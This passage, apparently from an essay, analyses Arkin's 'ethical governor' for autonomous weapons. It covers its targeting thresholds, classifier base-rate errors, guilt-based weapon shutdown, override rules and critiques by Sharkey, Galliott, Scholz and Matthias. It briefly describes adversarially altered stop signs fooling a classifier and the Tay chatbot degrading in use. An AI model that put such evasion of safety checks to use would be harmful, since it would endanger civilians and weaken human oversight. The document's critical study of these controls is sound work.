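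The prototype does give an answer to the harder problem, because it blocks an attack when the table doesn't allow the expected harm. But people made that judgement when they filled in the table and gave the target a number, and the software only looks up the result. Sharkey wanted human commanders to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. In a sense they would, but before the mission, without knowing that there would be a taxi beside the convoy.

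The table also leaves out facts that a commander would consider. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow listed several that affect how many civilian deaths an attack can justifiably cause, including other ways to reach the same military goal, the consequences of not attacking now, and the chance of another opportunity later. The convoy might be on an empty road ten minutes after leaving the hospital. A human pilot could follow it and wait, whereas the prototype approves the first proposal that meets its conditions.

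At level 5, the table permits any amount of collateral damage, so only the prohibitions can still block an attack. The law bans excessive harm even for the most important targets, so a real table would need an upper limit at this level or a separate decision by a commander.

### When the data leave out a hospital

Arkin's group did not discuss what happens when a hospital is missing from the sensor data, maps and intelligence. The governor's logic suggests that the attack would go ahead. The evidence generator would have no data from which to report a hospital nearby, so the interpreter would presumably find the hospital rule false, just as it would if no hospital were there.

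The prototype checks the target much more strictly than its surroundings. It won't fire unless the certainty that the target is a combatant exceeds a threshold. The published procedure sets no similar threshold for certainty that there is no hospital nearby, so the governor can't distinguish an area that someone has searched from one that nobody has.

The harm estimate might still protect the hospital. If the aircraft detects the hospital but misclassifies it as an ordinary building, damage to it would count in the same way as damage to the apartment building. This could be enough to block the attack at necessity level 2, but it would not be at level 5, where the table allows high damage.

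One remedy would be to add a third value, "unknown", and block any attack for which an important fact is unknown. Designers would then have to decide how thorough a search must be before an "unknown" becomes a "no". If they required too much searching, the robot could seldom fire in a town. Better image recognition could fill some gaps in the maps, but a building's purpose is not always visible from above. In *SAMChat* (2025), a model wrote captions for satellite images of known or suspected military sites. Some captions mentioned nothing military, even though an expert had labelled the images as military. A clinic in a converted school could be at least as hard to recognise.

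### How certain the robot has to be

When the robot's certainty about a target falls below the threshold that staff set, it can use tactics to increase that certainty, such as moving closer for a better view. Arkin thought that robots could do this more often than soldiers because they don't have to protect themselves.

The law sets no percentage for this threshold, but it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observed in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold that an attacker either meets or doesn't. The governor makes the same simplification, using a numerical threshold.

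Whatever number staff choose, the robot's certainty must match how often it is right. If it gives 100 figures a certainty of 0.95, about 95 of them should turn out to be combatants. This may not be true if the software learned from images with equal numbers of soldiers and civilians, and the robot then flies over a town where nearly everyone is a civilian.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20 are combatants. A hypothetical classifier correctly identifies 95% of the combatants and 95% of everyone else.

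- It correctly flags 19 of the 20 combatants.
- It wrongly flags 49 of the 980 civilians.

It has flagged 68 people, and only 19 of them are combatants. In the notation of probability:

P(combatant | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

A person the classifier flags therefore has a 28% chance of being a combatant, even though the classifier is "95% accurate". For 90% of the flagged people to be combatants, it would have to find the same 19 combatants while wrongly flagging only about two of the 980 civilians. In a place with 900 combatants and 100 civilians, the same classifier would flag 855 combatants and five civilians, so more than 99% of the flagged people would be combatants.

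A governor could deal with this by including the number of civilians in the area when it calculates certainty. It would then block most attacks in the town. Arkin's group expected to use probability to combine the sensors' identification with other intelligence, but had not yet settled on a method. It is therefore unclear whether a threshold of 0.9 in the governor would mean a 90% chance that a person is a combatant, or only that an image classifier gave him a score of 0.9.

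Mistakes of this kind also get past the governor's later checks. If the robot misidentifies five farmers as soldiers, the governor may find that its orders require an attack on them. The harm estimator will also count them as combatants, so it could report no collateral damage from an attack that kills five civilians. The table permits attacks with no reported collateral damage at every level of necessity.

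### Whether machines can identify combatants

In their later article, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner conceded that the accurate identification their design assumes was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but they expected machines to become better at it than people. They pointed to faster computers, a wider range of sensors than people have, and networks that combine information from many viewpoints.

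Sharkey saw no evidence for this optimism. He argued that robots lack adequate sensors and vision software, a definition of a civilian that programmers can turn into code, and the common sense to understand what is happening on a battlefield. He called the governor a "back-end system" because it relies on information from systems that still have to be built. That is a fair description of the prototype, but he was wrong to add that it had no inference engine, because its interpreter is a simple inference engine.

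He also thought that human-level discrimination might be beyond any computer, and he expected even limited visual discrimination in narrow settings to take up to fifty years. That forecast now looks too cautious. Four years later, Sparrow, himself a critic of autonomous weapons, wrote that existing systems could already reliably tell military from civilian objects in some settings, such as air combat and attacks on tanks. Recent tests nevertheless show that the task becomes much harder outside those settings.

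### Recent tests of recognition

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight kinds of publicly available image detector on new military footage from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The footage contained more than 10,000 labelled people and vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain, and part of it showed snow. Only the project's partners had access to the footage, so no public model could have trained on it.

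The best detector had an average precision of just under 30%, both from the air and from the ground. That is a low score, though it doesn't mean that the detector was right 30% of the time, because average precision depends on both how many objects a detector finds and how many false detections it makes. All the detectors had trouble with small objects seen from the air, which is how a robot aircraft would usually see a person.

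Liezenga and colleagues gave the detectors extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities, which improved their results from the air but made them worse from the ground. They concluded that capable systems still need training on military images. An army with a large archive of combat footage might therefore do much better, so we can learn little from the test about the best secret systems. But the test does show that an army can't assume a good civilian detector will work in war.

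Suitable training images are hard to find. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) found that an existing collection of drone images of military scenes did not cover the range of real conditions, such as night-time and thermal imagery. *ArmFormer* (2025), a system for recognising weapons, used about 8,000 high-quality images from a general web collection and a database of firearms in films. Footage from actual fighting looks different. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which studies systematic failures of image classifiers, includes images of military vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. These images have low resolution and show difficult conditions, whereas the study's ordinary test set has clear, mostly centred photographs of dogs.

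A robot that looks again to become more certain may repeat a systematic mistake. If its training images never included a particular farmer's tool, it might mistake the tool for a rifle from every angle and become more certain each time. A second angle could correct the mistake if glare had caused it.

None of these tests measured discrimination in the legal sense. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, army trucks and family cars into a single "vehicle" class, and soldiers and civilians into a single "person" class, so a detector could get a perfect score without identifying which people or vehicles the robot could lawfully attack.

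### Recognising an object and knowing a person's status

A robot that targets armed men first has to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, as Sparrow noted. It also has to find and count unarmed people, including children, or its harm estimate will be wrong. But recognising a rifle doesn't establish whether the man holding it is a legitimate target. In some war zones, men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A tank may be a decommissioned one in a playground. A wounded soldier lying still can look much like one lying in ambush. People use context to distinguish these cases, though they also make mistakes.

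The Israeli Harpy, a weapon that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, has the same limit. It compares a radar signal with a database to determine whether the radar is friendly. As Sharkey pointed out, it can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

The governor must positively identify an enemy before it permits an attack, so it should spare anyone it can't classify. This weakens Sharkey's point about definitions. He was right that the law's definition of a civilian, anyone who is not a combatant, is hard to program, but the governor doesn't need to establish that someone is a civilian to spare him. The rule works well against an army in uniform, but when fighters wear ordinary clothes, the robot has to judge from what people do, and the missing definition becomes a problem again.

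In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood answers the objection differently. He argues that the law mostly regulates how people use weapons, and that critics wrongly ask whether a machine could make every possible distinction anywhere. An anti-tank weapon that might mistake a bulldozer for a tank isn't unlawful in itself, but using it near a building site may be. In a war between regular armies, much of the task is recognising equipment and uniforms, which he says machines can already do.

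He also thinks that critics exaggerate the problem of surrender. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so nobody has to guess what he intends. A machine could recognise a white flag, or raised hands and a dropped weapon. He cites claims that South Korean sentry guns can already do this, although claims about a fixed gun on a border are limited evidence of what an aircraft could do over a battlefield.

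Wood admits that recognising the wounded is harder. In his view, an attacker's legal duty depends on the information reasonably available to him. A soldier clearing a trench may hear a wounded man scream and see that he can't fight, while the pilot of a fast aircraft usually can't know this, so the soldier has the stricter duty. But an army can't use a robot's poor sensors as a general excuse, because their limits help determine where it may lawfully send the robot.

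This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful everywhere, but it is a weaker defense of Arkin's proposal. If a commander keeps the robot away from building sites and towns, much of the protection comes from the commander's choice. The governor was supposed to provide a check when the robot encounters something its commander did not foresee, which requires accurate information about the scene.

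The case for relying on the governor is therefore strongest where there are few civilians and the targets are distinctive machines. Sparrow accepts that robots might outperform people in some operations of this kind, such as attacks on aircraft, warships or tanks within a limited area. He thinks using them against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

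Wood also regards wars without clear uniforms as harder, and even regular armies can blur the difference between civilian and military. He notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and make rapid assaults. A governor with a high threshold would seldom let a robot fire at such vehicles, even those on their way to attack. Commanders would then have a reason to lower the threshold, and the governor would apply the lower one just as strictly.

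## Other ways to build in limits

Arkin's governor checks an attack just before the robot fires. Designers seeking the same protection could instead put limits inside the behaviours that propose attacks, or withdraw weapons after an attack has gone wrong. A simpler option is to drop most of the rules and stop only attacks on a few protected people and places. Engineers have also built governors for unarmed robots, one of which learned its rules from examples.

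### Limits inside the robot's behaviours

Ethical behavioural control is meant to stop a robot from proposing unlawful attacks in the first place. The controller in Arkin's design contains many simple behaviours, each of which turns something the robot senses into a response. One might steer an aircraft around a hill, and another might attack enemy vehicles. Briggs gives the formula that combines them:

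ρ = C(G × B(S))

B(S) is the list of responses that the behaviours produce to the current stimuli, S. G is a list of weights that makes some behaviours count for more than others. C is a function that merges the weighted responses into the robot's overall response, ρ. (It has nothing to do with the rule set that Arkin also called C.) Behavioural control adds a condition on each behaviour, β_i:

∀s_j: β_i(s_j) → r_ij ∉ R_l-unethical

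For any stimulus s_j, the behaviour's response r_ij must not belong to the set of unethical lethal responses. The attack behaviour would include its own rule about hospitals, for example, so it would not propose bombing a convoy parked at a hospital's door. Briggs compares this to shovelling less coal into the steam engine so that Watt's governor has less to do.

The condition applies to each behaviour separately, whereas the governor checks the combined response. For example, the attack behaviour might set a lawful release point for a bomb while another behaviour turns the aircraft away from an incoming missile. The merged response could then release the bomb from a point that neither behaviour set, closer to an apartment building. A robot with behavioural control would therefore still need a governor.

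This part never got beyond a design. In his 2009 book, Arkin called it "initial thoughts" and expected it to need more research before general use.

### The ethical adapter and its guilt score

The ethical adapter exists as a prototype. It keeps a running number that Arkin's group called guilt and switches off weapons as the number rises. The group stressed that the robot doesn't feel anything. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where guilt is a response to a particular bad act and makes a person less likely to repeat it.

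After each attack, the robot estimates the harm that it actually caused, using its sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. The adapter compares this with the governor's estimate from before the attack. For each type of harm, i, it tests whether

d_i − d̂_i > t_i

where d_i is the actual harm, d̂_i is the predicted harm and t_i is a margin set by the designers. If the margin is zero, a single unexpected civilian death is enough to raise the score. Criticism from operators can raise it too.

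The size of the increase comes from a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck. In their version, the formula gives the probability that a person will feel guilty in some situation. Arkin and colleagues changed it to give an amount of guilt:

Guilt = a × (β − θ)

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

The four numbered β terms measure different kinds of harm, and each σ is a weight. The adapter gets τ from operators' input, and staff set the threshold, θ, for each robot before the mission. The scaling factor, a, depends on the mission's military necessity. It was 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

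In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombed an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground forces then found that two noncombatants had died, and the robot detected serious damage to a civilian building. The adapter then calculated the robot's guilt.

| Harm | Weight | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
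| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The total was 77. Multiplied by 0.75 for a mission of medium necessity, this gave 57.75. (The example left out θ and τ, which amounts to setting both to zero.)

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, with lower thresholds for more destructive weapons. The score of 57.75 was high enough to switch off the bombs, so the helicopter attacked its next target with missiles. That attack killed more noncombatants than predicted, which raised the score to the maximum of 100 and switched off every weapon. The robot could still do reconnaissance, but it could not fire again until people had reviewed the mission or an operator had overridden the adapter. Without an override, the score can only rise during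 a mission, so good conduct later in the mission doesn't restore any weapons.

The group said all the numbers were arbitrary, but some of the problems would remain with better ones. The robot's assessment raises the score only when the harm is worse than predicted. If the governor approves an attack predicted to kill 40 civilians and 40 die, the assessment adds nothing. The scaling factor also makes the adapter more lenient on important missions by lowering the score. The same two deaths and damaged building would have scored 77 on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity. The governor's table already permits more civilian harm in important attacks, so the scaling factor would loosen the limits a second time for the same reason.

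The score in the example also depends oddly little on the number of dead. The weight of 50 applied to a one-step error in severity, from no casualties to a low number, rather than to each death. If only one person had died, and this had still counted as one step, the score would have been 57 instead of 57.75.

*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, raises the more basic objection that software of this kind only starts to work after the weapon has done something terrible. Arkin accepts that guilt works this way. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a robot can make an acceptable decision and still get a bad result, through what philosophers call moral luck, and that the adapter makes a repetition less likely.

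This is a reasonable defence when the harm estimate is wrong. A robot that keeps underestimating the blast of its bombs will soon lose the use of them. The adapter does much less to protect civilians the robot mistakes for soldiers, because the score rises only if someone on the ground reports the mistake. Switching to a smaller weapon wouldn't help the next civilian it misidentifies either. Because each robot has its own score, ten aircraft with the same faulty software could each kill civilians before losing their weapons.

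The designers also planned to let a review after the mission add new prohibitions to the governor's memory. If one robot made a mistake, these prohibitions would protect people from other robots making the same one, but the group had not built this feature.

### A veto for protected people and signs

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, thought a governor like Arkin's was too ambitious. They called it "maximally-just" because it reasons about everything a robot may lawfully do, including how much civilian harm is proportionate. They expected such complex rules to introduce fatal errors of their own, especially where interests conflict. They also thought the governor would require the robot to carry out ethically obligatory lethal actions, although an obligation in Arkin's prototype can't make a robot fire.

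An alternative, "minimally-just" autonomy, lets a weapon's software only stop attacks. People choose the target and order the attack through the normal military process. As the weapon approaches, the software looks for protected symbols such as a red cross, protected sites, signs of surrender and people who are out of the fight. If it finds one that the planners did not expect, it abandons the order and follows a failsafe instruction, which might be to steer into open ground. It also keeps a log so that people can review what happened.

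The weapon doesn't need a rating of the target's importance or a table of acceptable deaths, so engineers could also add the veto to weapons that aren't lethal autonomous robots, such as ordinary guided missiles.

The veto protects far fewer people, however. In Arkin's convoy scenario, it could save the hospital, but nothing on the list covers the taxi or the apartment building. One incident that Galliott and Scholz say AI in weapons might prevent is a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. A passenger train carries no protective symbol, so their veto would have stopped that attack only if the designers had added a rule for trains. Galliott and Scholz can leave such cases to the people who order the strike. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, nobody has judged the particular attack, and the veto is a poor substitute for a governor.

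GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, claims that autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas (GIGA, 2026). Recognising a red cross is much easier because the symbol has a fixed shape and colour, but very few civilians in a city are near one.

An enemy could exploit the veto by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, which the law forbids, and that an army could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. The veto also responds only to protected things that the planners did not expect. If they already know about the symbol on the truck and have judged it false, the weapon will still attack. But if they wrongly dismiss the symbol on a real ambulance, the veto will not stop the attack.

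Enemies might also alter a symbol so that people still recognise it but software doesn't. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling ordinary wear to stop signs, and a classifier labelled them all 45-mile-per-hour speed signs. A second group tested software that located the sign in the scene before classifying it, and it was right every time. They attributed the difference to the first group's use of images that a person had already cropped around the sign, which a weapon would not have. This is encouraging, but it concerns one set of altered signs, and Galliott and Scholz agreed that the question needed more research.

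They wanted governments to share the software and training images openly, so that poorer countries could use the veto and researchers could find its weaknesses. Another remedy would be a protective emblem that also transmits a radio signal, with encryption to show that the signal is genuine.

A shared veto would also address a complaint from Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, who work on unmanned maritime systems. They found that existing approaches to robot ethics were either highly abstract or built into one robot's architecture in a way that others could not reproduce.

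Galliott and Scholz presented a conceptual model, not a prototype. They asked why armies should not begin testing such a veto, so they evidently did not think any weapon in service had one.

### Governors outside war

Arkin's project on armed robots ended around 2010, and he later adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stop a person's facial muscles from moving normally. A caregiver may then miss expressions of affection or distress, and the relationship can deteriorate. Arkin's group worked with researchers at Tufts University, with funding from the National Science Foundation, to design a robot that watches the patient and caregiver and steps in when they treat each other badly.

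The "intervening ethical governor" takes its rules from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. It turns cues such as raised voices into logical statements and selects a response. If the patient and caregiver start shouting, or one of them begins to leave the room, the robot may say something or make a gesture. A version of the adapter tracks estimates of shame, embarrassment, guilt and empathy, so that the robot can use subtler signals before anyone shouts or starts to leave. Arkin told Weng that the hard part was recognising when someone's dignity was at stake.

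Unlike the military governor, this robot has to act on its own initiative. Its mistakes are also much less serious. If it interrupts two people who are only joking loudly, it annoys them. The group can therefore test the rules on real people, and in 2017 it was running trials with volunteers aged 50 or older before moving on to patients. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a further project on how a robot can reconcile ethical theories that recommend different actions.

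*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) compares both of Arkin's governors with designs from other laboratories. Two of those designs are useful for thinking about weapons.

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Lab built an "ethical consequence engine", which simulates what would happen after each action a robot might take and predicts where people and other robots are going. It scores each action on how close people would come to danger, how close the robot would, and how near the robot would be to its goal, then picks the action with the best weighted total. The robot can therefore leave its task to intercept a person walking towards a hazard. The group ran one version on small e-puck robots and a later one on humanoid Nao robots.

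A weapon with such an engine might wait for a convoy to move away from the hospital, which Arkin's prototype can't do. But the engine's predictions depend on simple assumptions about how people move, which are less likely to hold when people are running from gunfire. A weighted sum is also risky in a weapon, since a large enough military gain could outweigh a civilian's death unless the designers added a separate prohibition.

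Ethan, a system by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, is designed for emergencies in which every option may break a rule. A planning program suggests several plans for an unmanned aircraft and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as the rules of the air or the duty not to hit people. Ethan ranks the plans by a fixed policy and selects the least bad. The researchers used model checking, a method that searches all the states a program can reach, to show that Ethan chose a plan with a violation only when the other plans were worse. The proof holds only if the labels are correct. If the planner fails to detect people in a field, Ethan may follow its policy and still send the aircraft there.

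Choosing the least bad plan makes sense for an aircraft with a failing engine, because it has to come down somewhere, but an armed robot can nearly always hold its fire. If a designer used Ethan's method in a weapon and forgot to include "do not attack" among the plans, the weapon would pick the least unlawful attack and carry it out.

Dennis and Fisher found the same weakness in all these systems, including Arkin's. The published tests either used very simple ways of gathering facts or supplied the facts in advance. They proposed an "ethical arbiter" that would receive evidence from several specialised programs, each handling one concern, such as safety or privacy. In a weapon, one program might look for hospitals and another for signs of surrender. Engineers could then test each program and verify the arbiter's reasoning separately. Dennis and Fisher had not built the arbiter, and they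 said the architecture alone solved none of the problems.

### Rules that a machine learns

Arkin did not let his armed robots use machine learning in the field. He told Weng that a robot might otherwise start to generalise about what counts as a target. He would allow learning after a mission, and his group suggested that a learning program might one day set the adapter's many weights and thresholds.

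GenEth, another design in Dennis and Fisher's survey, lets a machine learn rules before anyone uses it. Professional ethicists judge a series of cases, and the program learns a general principle from their answers. It scores each possible action on several features, such as preventing harm and respecting a person's autonomy, and compares two actions by the differences between their scores. For example, the learned principle might allow a large loss of privacy to avoid a small loss of safety.

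Researchers connected GenEth to a simulated Nao robot with six possible actions, including charging itself and reminding a patient to take medicine. The principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, each with its own combination of features. People can read these regions, and the system can cite them to explain a choice. A military version could learn from the judgements of military lawyers, which might reflect the meaning of words like "excessive" better than a single number does. The system would also learn the lawyers' mistakes, and might extend them to cases the lawyers never considered.

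Neural networks usually contain no readable list of this kind. Galliott and Scholz argued that they would be hard to question or supervise because they can't easily track their own reasoning. In 2018, they also thought that such networks did well in controlled settings but could not match people in open ones, such as roads and war zones. Learned systems have improved greatly since then. Galliott and Scholz also gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users while in service. It soon produced sexual and racist messages, so Microsoft withdrew it. A weapon that learned in use could likewise change after testing.

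A language model could in principle read rules of engagement in ordinary wording. Nobody would have to reduce the protection of a church to two true-or-false statements, and the rule could keep its exception for a gunner in the bell tower. But the rule would no longer have a fixed meaning. Officers could test the model on thousands of scenes and still be unable to list the conditions under which it would not fire. It might also interpret a rule in a way that permits something terrible, as Arvan feared.

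A safer design would let the learned model propose attacks and have a governor with fixed rules check them. The governor would block any proposal that broke a prohibition, as long as its evidence did not come from the same model.

A company that supplies a model can set limits too. Its contract might forbid an army to use the model in weapons that select their own targets, but a contract doesn't stop a weapon from firing, and if the army runs the model on its own computers, the company may never find out about a breach. A limit built into the model would have to rely on the model's input, and an image of a road with a request to label the trucks looks much the same whether it comes from a weapon or a traffic camera. If the company ran the model on its own servers, it could cut off the army's access, but a weapon that needed a constant connection would be of little use if its signal were jammed.

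### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the rules | Whether they can change in use | What can be verified | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural control | Designers, from the laws of war and rules of engagement | Not by learning | Each behaviour's responses, but not automatically their combination | Design only |
| Ethical adapter | Designers and commanders set the weights and thresholds | The formula stays fixed; weapons go off as guilt rises | The calculation and the shutdown, but not the truth of the damage reports | Simulation |
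| Minimal veto | Designers, from the law on protected people and objects | No, the constraints are hard-coded | How well it recognises symbols and signs in tests | Conceptual model |
| Parkinson's governor | Designers, from guides to occupational therapy | The rules stay fixed; the emotion estimates change | Whether its interventions help, in trials with people | Trials with older volunteers by 2017 |
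| Consequence engine | Designers choose the scores and weights | The rules stay fixed; the predictions change | The choice between predicted outcomes, after conversion to logic | Small robots |
| Ethan | Designers rank the principles | The ranking depends on the context | That it follows the ranking, if the plans have correct labels | Case studies with unmanned aircraft |
| GenEth | A program, from ethicists' judgements | Designers can fix them before use | People can inspect the learned regions | Simulated robot |
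| Learned model with written rules | Commanders and lawyers, in ordinary language | The wording can stay fixed while the interpretation varies | Behaviour on test cases, but not a full list of conditions | A possibility considered here, not a specific system |

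## Accepting responsibility before a mission and overriding the governor

In Arkin's design, people rate the target's importance, set the certainty threshold and decide which rules are active. His group built the responsibility advisor to show operators what responsibility they accept when they send out a robot with those settings. The advisor also handles requests to override the governor.

### What the operator sees before launch

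Arkin and colleagues wanted to be able to trace responsibility to a person when the robot does wrong because somebody overrode the governor, and also when nobody intended any wrong but the rules were faulty or somebody applied them badly. The prototype takes the operator through five steps.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training. A server standing in for the Defense Department's network checks them.
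2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. At this stage the operator can compare missions, read their history and rehearse one in simulation.
3. The screen shows the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, and the operator ticks a box for each. After each one come case studies from the news, with the laws of war that apply and a rating for relevance.
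4. The operator does the same for any prohibitions that are new or have changed since the training date.
5. The operator types a name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

Obligations get the closest attention because nothing else in this design can justify lethal force. The explanations are supposed to show why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies combatants and how it keeps its response proportionate. Operators learn the prohibitions in training, so someone whose training is up to date may see none of them before launch.

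The full design would go further by showing the operator expert ethicists' opinions of similar past missions and requiring the operator to confirm having read them. It also assigns responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code. In the prototype's five steps, however, the operator is the only person who signs for the mission.

Arkin's group tested the advisor by having an experimenter play a first-time user on two missions. For the funeral mission, the advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to fire on enemy targets and the ban on firing near cultural property. The other mission used an unmanned aircraft and was based on a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot in the video is then told to kill the wounded man. For the unmanned version, the advisor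 displayed the rules on prisoners.

The test showed that the right text appeared on the screen. Arkin's group left it to later experiments to test whether operators who read the text obey the law more often than those who don't. The Apache video gives some reason to doubt that they do. Military pilots learn the law in training, so another reminder before take-off might not have changed what this pilot did. A governor that blocked the last shot would have done more to protect the wounded man.

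### Overrides in both directions

The governor's decision is stored as a true-or-false value called "permission to fire". An override reverses it.

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| May fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| May fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

Logicians call this relation "exclusive or": the weapon can fire if the governor permits it or the operator overrides, but not both.

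A single operator can stop an attack immediately from the console, without reading an explanation first. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this control is "like a big red button".

Two people must authorize an attack that the governor forbids, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. Each sends a separate coded message. The messages must arrive in the right order, and neither may come from the vehicle or station that launched the robot. The advisor logs the override and sends a report to military lawyers and to unnamed "International Authorities".

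Arkin's group drew on Walzer to justify letting humans override the governor's refusal to fire. Walzer thought that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt for it. The group wanted the robot always to obey the law, and only humans to be able to set the law aside. But they did not recommend this override and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing."

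They did not discuss one hazard in the table. The same override signal stops an attack the governor permits and enables one it forbids. Suppose an operator sees a child near the target and overrides the governor to stop the attack. If the governor detects the child at the same moment and withdraws its permission, the operator's signal would enable the weapon. The two-person requirement should prevent this, but separate commands for "stop" and "permit" would remove the danger.

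### An officer wants to strike a forbidden target

An enemy gunner in a church tower is shooting at a platoon in the street below. A robot aircraft identifies him, and its controller proposes a missile strike. The governor blocks the strike because the gunner is near a cultural landmark, and its rule has no exception for military necessity. The captain in charge decides to override the governor.

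The advisor shows the captain the rule and explains why the attack would break it. She can also open any relevant expert opinions and the text of the law. She ticks the rule to confirm that she understands the violation, and sends her code. A major, her immediate superior, sends his. The advisor checks both codes, lifts the rule and sends out its report. When the captain tries to fire, a warning describes the violation again, and she has to pull the trigger a second time. Arkin's group would now treat the robot as an extension of the officers rather than as autonomous, and the officers must accept all responsibility for the strike.

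None of these steps establishes whether the attack is necessary. If the two officers wanted to bomb the funeral because the enemy's commander was there, they would go through the same screens and send the same codes. The advisor makes sure they know which rule they are breaking and leaves a record for the lawyers who would judge the attack afterwards.

The governor blocked the attack before estimating the harm to the people sheltering in the church. Arkin and colleagues describe an override both as lifting particular rules and as switching the permission to fire. If the captain only lifts the rule, the governor can check the proposal again and may find that the missile would kill too many people. If she switches the permission directly, the missile could be fired without any estimate of the deaths. Arkin and colleagues wanted the system to keep displaying violations during an override, but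 the warnings they describe concern prohibitions and missing obligations, not the number of likely deaths.

### Matthias's objection

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the comparison with a steam governor is "dangerously misleading". He said that the designers and operators of an armed robot have a conflict of interest that did not exist with the steam governor, and that this makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

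A mill owner wants the governor on his steam engine to work, because an engine that runs too fast can wreck his machinery and injure his workers. An army's ethical governor, by contrast, mainly protects people outside the army, such as civilians in enemy territory and enemy soldiers who have surrendered. When the governor blocks an attack, the army could lose a battle. The army also writes the mission's rules, chooses the settings and holds the override codes, so it can loosen the limit whenever the limit puts it at a disadvantage.

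Matthias developed the point in an interview published by Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. He thought the purpose of morality was to let people decide impartially. Impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy, which no army wants, so he expected armies to program an interpretation that favours their own side. He also objected that military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, so voters can't hold them to account.

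Even if the rules were good, somebody would have to check that the program follows them. Matthias pointed out that neither the public nor the enemy, who has an interest in decent treatment, can read the code. He wanted independent designers, public code and democratic approval, but he doubted that any government would meet these conditions and preferred an international ban.

Amanda Sharkey (2017) reports in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* that Matthias thought "ethical advisor" would be a more accurate name, because the military can adjust or override the governor when it considers the necessity high enough.

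Matthias's 2011 paper also rejected the idea that ethics works like a steam governor's feedback loop, with people behaving morally by correcting departures from a "reference ethical action". He thought this left out conscience and dissent. He returned to dissent in *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non-humans* (2020). Two soldiers may agree on all the facts about a target and on the rules that apply, yet disagree about whether to shoot because their values differ. A machine that follows a program can't dissent in this way. When Arkin's governor blocks an order, it applies a decision that its designers made earlier. The people in charge of the program can reverse that decision, whereas a commander can punish a soldier for refusing to shoot but can't directly change the soldier's conscience.

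### How far the objection holds

"Impossible" is too strong, because armies have their own reasons to obey the law, including the practical ones that Arkin gave. The event behind the cemetery scenario is a small piece of evidence for this. According to a news report that Arkin and colleagues cite, the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral in 2006, giving up a tactical advantage even though no software prevented the strike.

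Matthias also argued that two of the Kosovo rules of engagement in Arkin's book contradict each other, but this example is weaker against the prototype than he thought. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects. The other makes enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets, and he read it as covering airliners. In the prototype, a prohibition always defeats an obligation, so the robot would not attack an airliner it recognised as civilian.

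The contrast with the steam engine is also imperfect, because steamboat crews had a reason to defeat a device that limited them. They sometimes tied down the safety valves on their boilers to get more speed, although an explosion could kill them. The US Congress responded to boiler explosions with stricter inspection laws, notably in 1852. This history weakens Matthias's claim that the conflict is peculiar to armed robots, but it supports his demand for outside control.

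The conflict is probably worst when a war is going badly or an army believes that its enemy has fewer limits. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* describes a similar fear in Washington and Beijing that restraint would give the other side an advantage. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues that autonomy in weapons is hard to regulate partly because its military value is hard to give up. Neither is about ethical governors, but the same pressure would apply to a governor that blocks attacks an enemy's robots would carry out.

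### What two keys, logs and lawyers can prevent

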